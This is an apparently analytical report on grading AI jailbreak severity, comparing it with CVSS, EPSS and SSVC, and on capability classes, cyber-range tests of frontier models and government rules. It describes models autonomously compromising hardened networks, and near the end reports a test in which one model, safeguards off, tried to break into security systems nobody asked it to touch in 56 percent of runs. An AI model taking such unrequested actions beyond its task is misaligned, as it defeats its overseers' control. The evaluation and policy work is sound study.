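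In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that a weaker model can be the greater danger. He thinks no single task holds most criminal groups back, so they would gain more from a private agent that helps with every stage of a break-in than from one brilliant exploit. This is a forecast about how criminals will work, but it shows that measuring capability gain can miss a model that greatly improves what ordinary criminals can do without improving on what the best experts can do.

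### Marginal risk and its critics

Marginal risk is the harm that a model or jailbreak makes possible beyond what attackers could do anyway. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends measuring marginal risk and notes that NIST's guidelines on misuse take a similar approach. CJS applies the concept to jailbreaks through capability gain.

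The best argument for grading by marginal risk is that it measures what a decision can change. If the government takes a model offline over something Haiku 4.5 can also do, attackers switch to Haiku 4.5 and defenders lose their best tool. A grader who ignored what is already available without the model would also have to treat a textbook chapter on hacking as a hazard each time a model repeated it.

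A series of small increases in danger can escape notice when each model is compared only with the one before. If each new model lets attackers do 25 percent more damage than its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attackers can do more than nine times as much damage as at the start (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026, would reveal the increase but make grades less useful for deciding what to fix now.

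The measure also fails when jailbreaks of two companies' models expose the same skill. Each company can say that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing while the other still works. Both jailbreaks then get CJS-0, and neither company has to act, even though attackers would lose the skill if both fixed their models. A grader could avoid this by treating the two jailbreaks as one finding and asking what attackers would lose if both companies fixed it.

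A single careless release can also lower grades across the industry. Once a strong model is available without effective safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model are graded as less severe, so careful companies have less reason to spend money on safeguards. The lower grades are uncomfortable but may be correct. If everyone really has access to the same capability, a stricter classifier on Fable 5 mostly inconveniences defenders. The danger is that graders will declare two tools equivalent too soon, since running a large open-weight model requires expensive hardware and some expertise, while using a jailbroken chatbot requires only an account.

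CSIS adds that the same model poses different risks depending on who uses it. It compares an attacker's money, skill and access to a partly built ladder, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. A state hacking agency may need only one more rung, which the model provides, while a teenager may need ten, get nine from the model, and still be unable to attack anything. A grader who gives a single score for capability gain has to choose one of these attackers or average over them.

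Officials need to know the marginal risk to decide whether to withdraw a model, but they need to know the total risk to decide how fast hospitals must replace old equipment. A CJS-0 grade is not evidence that the total risk is low.

### Equal totals and unequal risks

The total score can mislead even graders who agree about the baseline. It measures risk fairly only if a point multiplies the risk by the same factor on every axis, which Anthropic does not claim. The effect of a point on one axis also must not depend on the scores on the others.

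Two jailbreaks could each score a total of 5. The first is secret and works on one target, but produces devastating output (capability gain 4, breadth 0, ease 1, discoverability 0). The second is public and gives modest help with several tasks (capability gain 1, breadth 1, ease 1, discoverability 2). The table multiplies a starting risk of 1 by a factor for each point, under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Secret, devastating jailbreak | Public, modest jailbreak |
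|---|---|---|
| Every point triples the risk | 243 | 243 |
| A point of capability gain multiplies it by 10, other points by 3 | 30,000 | 810 |
| A point of discoverability multiplies it by 100, other points by 3 | 243 | 270,000 |

The secret jailbreak is 37 times as dangerous as the public one under the second assumption, but the public one is more than 1,000 times as dangerous under the third. Both assumptions are defensible, because better output can make a minor harm disastrous, and publishing a prompt can spread it from one team to many thousands of people. Since the totals are equal in every row, a reader who sees only the total can't tell which jailbreak to fix first.

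The factors are not independent either, because the effect of ease depends on who knows the technique. If only five experts know it, going from difficult to easy adds no attackers, because all five can already make it work. If 10,000 people read about it online and 50 of them are experts, the same change raises the number of attackers from 50 to 10,000, a factor of 200. The score rises by 2 points in both cases.

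Equal totals will be common. If graders use whole numbers, 108 combinations of scores pass the stopping rule, and 22 of them add up to 5. Fixing the arithmetic would require data on how much damage each kind of jailbreak has done, and little such data exists so far.

### What CVSS gets right and wrong

Security teams have used CVSS, which Anthropic's scale is modeled on, for about two decades, so researchers have had time to find out how well graders agree and whether high scores predict attacks.

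In version 3.1, a grader answers eight questions. Four concern how hard the attack is: whether it works over the internet, how complex it is, what access rights it requires, and whether a user has to do something such as click a link. Three concern what the attacker can do to the system, namely read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or shut the system down (availability). The eighth, called Scope, asks whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. Each answer stands for a fixed number. When the damage stays within the component, the formula is:

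impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A are the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, much as in the CJS stopping rule. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, fitted the constants to experts' rankings of real flaws, so the score reflects expert opinion about severity more than recorded damage.

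Suppose a flaw lets anyone take full control of a server over the internet, with no password and no action by a user. Its impact is 5.87 and its exploitability 3.89, so it scores 9.8, which is critical. If a second grader agrees on seven of the eight answers but decides that a user must first open a page, the interaction factor drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.8, which is high. Under a 2019 directive, US federal agencies had 15 days to fix a critical flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days to fix a high one, so this disagreement could double the deadline.

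Graders disagree even about some of the most common types of flaw. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) describes a survey in which 196 professionals who use CVSS gave inconsistent answers on user interaction, how an attacker reaches the system and Scope. In a follow-up survey of 59 of them, 68 percent gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had before. An assessment typically took about five minutes.

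CVSS graders answer mostly factual questions with defined options, yet they still disagree with one another and with their own earlier grades. Jailbreak graders may have the same problem because their job is harder. A CJS grader has to judge how useful an output would be to an expert attacker, compared with every other available tool. FIRST has also kept revising CVSS itself. Version 4.0, released in 2023, dropped the Scope metric and replaced the formula with a lookup table.

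Even if graders scored flaws consistently, CVSS would not be a good guide to which ones attackers use. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the basic score covers a flaw's own properties and doesn't estimate the chance of an attack in any given period. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) reviews an earlier study of roughly 132,000 scored flaws that found no clear correlation between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. In 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar ones they had not, and found that CVSS did no better than random choice. The best guide was whether criminals were selling an exploit.

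*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft patched between April and July 2024. Attackers had exploited 13 of them, and 12 of those had CVSS scores above 7. This is weak evidence that CVSS can pick out the flaws attackers exploit, because it also put too many of the other flaws into its high-priority categories.

### From severity scores to decisions

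The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days and updates the estimate daily. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, EPSS is trained on past attacks and uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw. The newsletter reports that security teams using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that a CVSS strategy requires.

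EPSS still misses many flaws that attackers exploit. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, of flaws known to have been exploited. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found that fewer than 20 percent of these flaws had ever scored above 50 percent on EPSS before joining the list. Another 22 percent had no score before anyone knew about the attacks.

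These results mean that a low EPSS score is poor evidence of safety, but they make EPSS look worse than it is. Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before its existence is public, and no system that scores published flaws could warn about those attacks. A team can also start with the highest-scoring flaws even if none reaches 50 percent. And the date on which CISA lists a flaw isn't the date of the first attack.

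The same idea would be hard to apply to jailbreaks. EPSS is trained on many organisations' records of attacks on software, but most of the evidence about who uses a jailbreak, and for what, is in the developer's private logs.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the total score with a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. SC Media's *New CISA guidance seeks to assist in vulnerability patching prioritization* explains that the questions in CISA's version cover whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives them and what it could do to an organisation's essential work. The four outcomes, from least to most urgent, are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Two organisations can reach different outcomes for the same flaw if only one of them depends on the affected machine.

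Using a decision tree still requires judgement. In the comparison of Microsoft flaws, the SSVC outcome for exploited flaws depended heavily on the researchers' assumptions about harm to the organisation's mission and the public's wellbeing, and less on the exploitation itself. This is partly by design, since a flaw in an unimportant machine should rank low, but it also lets an organisation postpone a repair by deciding that the machine isn't important. Anyone who reads the answers given in the tree can see where it did so, which is an advantage over a summed score.

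The US government adopted this approach for its civilian agencies on June 10, 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding order that sets repair deadlines according to four questions:

- Can the public reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Does a successful attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every catalogued flaw, and each agency answers the first for its own systems. When a flaw meets all four conditions, including total control, the agency has three days to fix it, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 can therefore wait longer than one with 8.1 if nobody is exploiting the first and outsiders can't reach the machine it is on. In some cases agencies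 must also check whether an intruder got in before they patched the flaw (CISA, 2026), a step that no severity score would prompt.

Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, notes that agencies have 180 days, until December 7, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its matching rules. It is too early to know whether agencies will repair the right flaws faster.

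CISA issued the order two days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. CISA based its response to software flaws on attacks and exposure, but Commerce had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. The questions in CISA's procedure are narrow enough to check. An official could ask equally narrow questions about a jailbreak, such as whether anyone has used it in an attack or whether the model can complete the task without human help.

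### Who grades, and on what evidence

Developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper argue that this pushes grades down, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testers. A written record of a serious flaw could also help someone who later sues the company. Most developers don't publish their criteria, so a jailbreak that one gives its top grade may hardly interest another. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the developer of Grok a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

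Under CJS, a developer that wants a low grade can either play down what its own model did or emphasise what competitors' models can do. Anthropic did the second in its June test, whether or not the test's conclusion was right.

The company that reports a jailbreak may have interests too. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so a low grade would protect its investment and sales. But it also builds competing AI models, so it would benefit if customers lost confidence in Claude. It is also helping to draft the severity scale. Some of these interests conflict, and nothing public shows that any of them influenced Amazon's report. They are still a reason for someone else to repeat the tests, whichever company is right.

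Anthropic was in the opposite position when its researchers assessed GLM-5.3, a competitor's model, and called its safeguards lax. Outsiders could check that judgement because Z.ai had published the weights. CAISI had published its own assessment of the model's hacking skills twelve days earlier and ranked it first among open-weight models.

Closed models are harder for a government to check. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it had to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. To measure their full hacking skill, it also needed non-public versions without the outer safeguards. If a company refused to provide such a version, officials would have to find a jailbreak themselves or rely on what others told them.

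After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and a large amount of computing power. This will give officials better evidence, though they will depend on Anthropic for much of it.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose that every developer publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. A researcher who disagrees with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval. It would also have to include the case in published statistics, which would reveal a habit of giving low grades. They also want confidentiality agreements that let researchers warn governments and other affected companies.

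Anthropic already does some of this for hacking. It has published its criteria, and anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, then tell other developers about it. However, the programme doesn't pay. In Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, participants need the company's permission to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that the hacking programme is more open because the government put pressure on Anthropic over hacking, not because the risk is greater.

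For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, alert every affected company at once and publish how long each fix took. Software security has had a similar organisation since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. The tool works only if AI companies choose to respond. Gleave has a stake in this, since FAR.AI could gain work if outsiders did more of the grading.

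A clearinghouse would remove the most obvious conflict of interest but would still have to choose a baseline. CSIS suggests that CAISI and other agencies develop tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model. A clearinghouse could use these results to publish a dated list of comparison models, with how many attempts each got and whether its safeguards were on. Researchers could then challenge a score of zero for capability gain by rerunning the comparison.

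Funding could again compromise its independence. Under the proposal, the AI companies would contribute to the grading standard and pay the researchers' rewards. The CERT Coordination Center, by contrast, doesn't depend on the companies whose flaws it handles, because it belongs to an institute that the US government funds.

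## Sorting whole models into capability classes

One official in the June dispute said that, regardless of the jailbreak, any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. This rule relies on a capability class, a category that a developer or government assigns to a whole model according to what it can do. Finding a jailbreak doesn't change a model's class. The class is meant to settle in advance how strong the safeguards must be, so that officials and a company don't have to decide this during a dispute.

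### From a threat scenario to a class

Developers start with a threat scenario, a detailed description of one kind of attack that covers the attacker, the techniques, each step and the likely damage. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to begin with the worst plausible outcomes and to study past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and disrupted companies around the world. If most attackers today fail at writing a reliable exploit for well-protected software, a model that can write one would remove the main obstacle.

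Next the developer states a threshold in words, for instance that a model can build such exploits without human help. The developer can't test this by having the model attack a real power company, so it uses benchmarks, simulated networks, and experts who attack real products in a laboratory as proxies. Staff judge from the combined results whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer must apply the class's safeguards before release, and in some cases during training.

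Companies could draw the line in other ways. The Forum describes risk thresholds, which set an unacceptable probability or amount of harm. These come closest to what people care about, but nobody can estimate the numbers reliably. A compute threshold is set by the number of calculations used to train a model, which is easy to count, but more calculation does not always mean more danger. An outcome threshold describes one specific attack and how far the model would advance it. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds for cyber as a compromise between what they can measure and what they want to know.

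### What each company counts as crossing the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two classes, High and Critical. Critical depends partly on zero-day exploits (attacks that use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) and hardened targets (systems deliberately made difficult to attack). The table compares OpenAI's thresholds with those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose wording comes from the Forum's February 2026 guide.

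| Company and class | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone |
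| Anthropic, cyber operations | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new exploit chains or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

These definitions would sort some models differently. Suppose a model can build an exploit for a hardened browser, but only with an expert correcting it. It does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires the model to work alone. It probably meets Anthropic's, because enhancing an expert's attack counts as much as automating one. Google DeepMind's definition is the only one of the three based on marginal risk. Applying it would require estimating how many attackers would use the model and how much more damage they would do, which makes it the hardest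 to check.

Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a capability level. Under the first versions of Anthropic's policy, each level required a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Those versions had no level for cyber operations, which Anthropic promised only to keep assessing. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, eleven days after the Forum's guide appeared, and the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by July. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its actual thresholds so that it can study a model more closely before the model becomes dangerous. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber, but the company judged that the model had not reached the actual threshold.

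The Forum found that developers across the industry repeatedly describe two kinds of model, one that lets unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks and one that carries out an entire attack alone. Developers qualify the first with undefined words like "significant" or "material". They also say little about how much a model would help skilled state hacking groups, which could cause the greatest harm. CJS instead gives more weight to help for professionals. A company that used both approaches could put a model in a low class because novices gain little from it, then give its jailbreaks high grades because experts gain a lot.

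Meta's outcome thresholds are more concrete. One is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, meaning it is fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication. A tester can build such a network and check whether a model can take it over, which is roughly what AISI has now done.

### The evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cyber vague and said the Critical one "sounds extremely high". Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI decided that a model had crossed the Critical threshold.

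OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in two stages. On August 7, 2026, while the model was still in development, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber skill in Astra. This is a weaker claim than saying Astra had the skill, but a cautious developer has to act on it, because waiting for proof would leave a possibly dangerous model under the old safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) firmly concluded that the model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, met the threshold. OpenAI has since put other models in the same class, including GPT-6 Cyber.

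The first test was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits from known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. During this test, it also found and used two zero-days that were not among the 20 flaws.

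Experts then directed Astra at real products. It broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, so that opening a web file was enough to run commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. These results are severe, but the threshold covers "many" hardened systems and every level of severity. The published examples cover one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI's staff had to judge that the skill would carry over to the rest.

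Results from an outside test were more mixed. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave the model 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
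| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database that let an attacker run commands on the server. Yet Irregular concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict OpenAI. Irregular ran its browser challenge with the sandbox turned off, whereas the exploit in OpenAI's test escaped the sandbox. The two may also define "hardened" differently, and that definition could decide whether a model is in the top class. The Frontier Model Forum had already warned that companies lack an agreed definition of best practice in security.

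The difficulty labels are also unreliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on either. People had predicted the difficulty, and what is hard for them evidently differs from what is hard for a model. A developer who used the labels to judge how close a model was to a threshold could easily be wrong.

### The UK's hardest cyber range

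AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out an attack over many steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route for an attacker. AISI reports that a later version of the same model completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. A capability class based on the earlier version would therefore have been out of date even though no new model had been released.

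AISI did not plant an attack route in its next range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes three separate Windows domains for corporate work, management and research. The defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. A model started with a network connection but no login, and its goal was to take administrator control of the research systems.

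AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. One other GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
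| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it, and nobody has published how long human attackers would take.

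AISI found the models' methods more striking. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen in earlier ranges. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI sees the results as support for OpenAI's Critical rating. The results are relevant to the second of OpenAI's two conditions, a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

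The results only partly support that condition. AISI had mistakenly set up the network so that the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the externally facing machines. The models therefore started more like an intruder who already has a foothold than like an outsider. This makes the results good evidence that the models can devise a new attack, but weaker evidence that they can carry one out from start to finish. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately. It had also turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

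### What a passed test shows about a defended target

Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team watched the network or responded to alerts. Real companies often have such a team or hire another firm to provide one. An intruder in a real network can lose access as soon as someone notices, but a model in the range faced no penalty for being noisy, slow or clumsy.

Speed matters as much as success. If defenders have a 5 percent chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out, the intruder's chance of lasting t hours is 0.95ᵗ.

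| Run | Hours needed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest | 5.3 | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's median | 15.4 | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra's median | 42.6 | 11% |

The 5 percent figure is invented, and a model might behave differently if it detected that defenders were looking for it. But the calculation shows how two models with perfect scores in the range could perform very differently against defenders. The last row should not reassure defenders much, because an attacker who tried ten such companies, with an 11 percent chance at each, would get into at least one about 70 percent of the time.

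Models may also be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other skills. In Irregular's smaller exercises, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52 percent on evasion, up from 51. The jump might therefore be smaller on a range with active defenders than it was on Zero Energy, though one set of exercises is weak evidence.

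In other ways the test may understate the danger. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. A larger network is harder to navigate, but it has more old machines, forgotten accounts and people who click on links for an attacker to exploit.

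Zero Energy is now saturated, meaning that success rates on it can no longer show which of the two Astra models is more likely to succeed. A model with a true success rate of 95 percent would solve all 12 runs about half the time, and one with a rate of 80 percent would still do so about 7 percent of the time. The models still differ in time and cost, as the table of runs shows. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI had predicted that its undefended ranges would become saturated. It built Zero Energy partly to stay ahead of this, but the range was saturated after one round of testing.

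The same problem affects AISI's measure of how fast cyber skill is growing. The institute estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of an expert's work) that the model completes with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the horizon at 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with AISI's estimate of 8 months a few months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then completed nearly all the longest tasks, so their horizon is at least as long as those tasks, but AISI can't tell from them how much longer it is.

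A saturated test can still help place a model in a capability class, because it shows that the model is above a certain line. But OpenAI has no cyber class above Critical. A future model that could defeat a fully staffed security team would get the same label as GPT-6 Astra, so the label would give no reason to tighten the safeguards further.

### How governments decide which models to cover

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA are responsible for designing the tests. The Commerce Department is only consulted, yet it restricted Fable 5 ten days after the order, before anyone could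 have run the new process. The order does not specify what happens if officials and the company still disagree when the 30 days end.

The government is measuring danger in secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that both the cyber tests and the threshold that brings a model under the order are classified, and that officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate". The White House also kept private the voluntary framework completed in August, which was supposed to help companies find out whether a model in development would be covered. There is a decent case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train on them, deliberately or not, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. Secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend, because companies can't plan for a threshold they don't know, and outsiders can't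 tell whether officials apply the same one to every company.

The published rules in California, New York and the European Union start from measures such as training compute, revenue and capability rather than danger. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its RAISE Act to take the same approach. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations meets this test. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, taking into account its benchmark results and number of users.

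| Rule | What brings a model under it | Does it measure danger? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Cyber skill above a classified threshold | Yes, with classified tests |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | No |
| EU AI Act | Presumption at 10²⁵ calculations, or designation | Partly |

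A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A model with a trillion parameters, all in use at each step, would reach California's compute threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The great advantage of a compute rule is that the developer can work this out before training starts, whereas the model's skill only becomes apparent afterwards. But a small model can gain much of a larger one's skill with far less computing by learning from its answers, and developers keep finding ways to get more skill from the same amount of computing. Revenue has even less to do with danger. It helps lawmakers identify which companies can afford the paperwork, but a small company with a model that is very good at hacking would escape the heavier duties.

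The California law uses compute and revenue to determine which developers it covers, and addresses danger only after that. Large developers set their own thresholds for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and must publish how they make that judgment. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. For cyber, the law's definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not help for a human hacker. The law therefore includes only one of the two ideas that the Frontier Model Forum found across the industry. According to GovAI, the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for the laws in all three places, which may be why lawmakers left so much to the companies.

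The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining the approaches, with compute as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would then compare it with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable in the relevant field. Developers could then skip expensive tests on many large but harmless models, but the compute filter would still miss a small, specialised hacking model.

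*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would move the job of defining danger from the companies to the federal government. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set common hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

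It is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because inspectors can weigh the radioactive material in a building and calculate roughly how far it would spread, while nobody has a comparable unit for hacking skill. Compute is the one quantity that is easy to count, but it is a poor substitute. Six months is also a short time to agree on levels, given that AISI's hardest test took five months to build and failed to separate the best models in its first use.

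Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the voluntary process is already largely mandatory in practice.

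### What happened when governments defined "intrusion software"

Governments have tried before to restrict hacking tools by describing what the tools do. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added a category called "intrusion software". Its members were responding to companies that had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

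To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective measures. It also had to extract or change data, alter the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside, or both. The countries controlled the systems and programs used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology (in export law, technical information) needed to develop it, but not intrusion software itself.

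Security researchers objected that this wording described their own work. Every exploit, regardless of who wrote it or why, changes a program's path so that it runs someone else's instructions. In 2014 Sergey Bratus and colleagues argued that the wording also covered techniques used in defensive products, some of which alter running programs to protect them. The control on technology worried people most, because a detailed report on how to exploit a flaw is information for developing an exploit. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might need a licence to tell the company about it.

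In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the control. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for products with zero-day exploits. Google said it might need thousands of licences, even to discuss flaws with its own staff abroad. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was uncertain about Japan's rules. After more than 200 critical comments, the Commerce Department shelved its proposal and the US government went back to renegotiate the control. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report on Fable 5 in 2026 and sided with Anthropic, joined the US delegation as a technical expert.

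The countries agreed on the main changes in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and narrowed the restrictions on tools that operate intrusion software to only those that command and control it. The new text defines disclosure as finding, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it. The exemption depends on who receives the information and why. The technical description of an exploit stayed almost unchanged, because the negotiators had found no wording that covered attackers' exploits without also covering defenders'. The United States did not bring its own version into force until 2022.

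A capability threshold has the same difficulty, since OpenAI's description of Critical skill would also fit an ideal tool for testing a bank's defences. The consequences need not be as bad, because a class can simply require better safeguards, whereas an export control can make an ordinary email to a colleague illegal. But when a government attaches a ban or a licence requirement to the class, as the Commerce Department did in June with Anthropic's models, defenders lose access along with everyone else. The department's demand for licences for foreign staff also revived one of the complaints from 2015.

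### Whether the class belongs to the model or to the deployed system

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so they belong in the same class if classes apply to models. If classes apply to deployed systems instead, Fable 5 could be in a lower class for as long as its classifiers keep working.

The second approach better reflects the risk the public faces. It also rewards developers for good safeguards, whereas under the first a company could spend heavily on protection without changing its model's class. However, a class that depends on safeguards could change quickly. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement in one layer of protection, but a new jailbreak could quickly reverse it. A model's underlying skill usually changes only when somebody trains it further or gives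 it better tools.

Safeguards on the public version also don't apply to the model inside the company. OpenAI's plan for Astra covers two dangers: criminals misusing it, and the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody requested, which could happen during development. To test for the second, OpenAI gave models very hard exploit tasks and left tempting security systems within reach. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra is much better at hacking, so a class based on skill alone would rank it as more dangerous in every respect, even though it seems less likely to take harmful actions that nobody requested.

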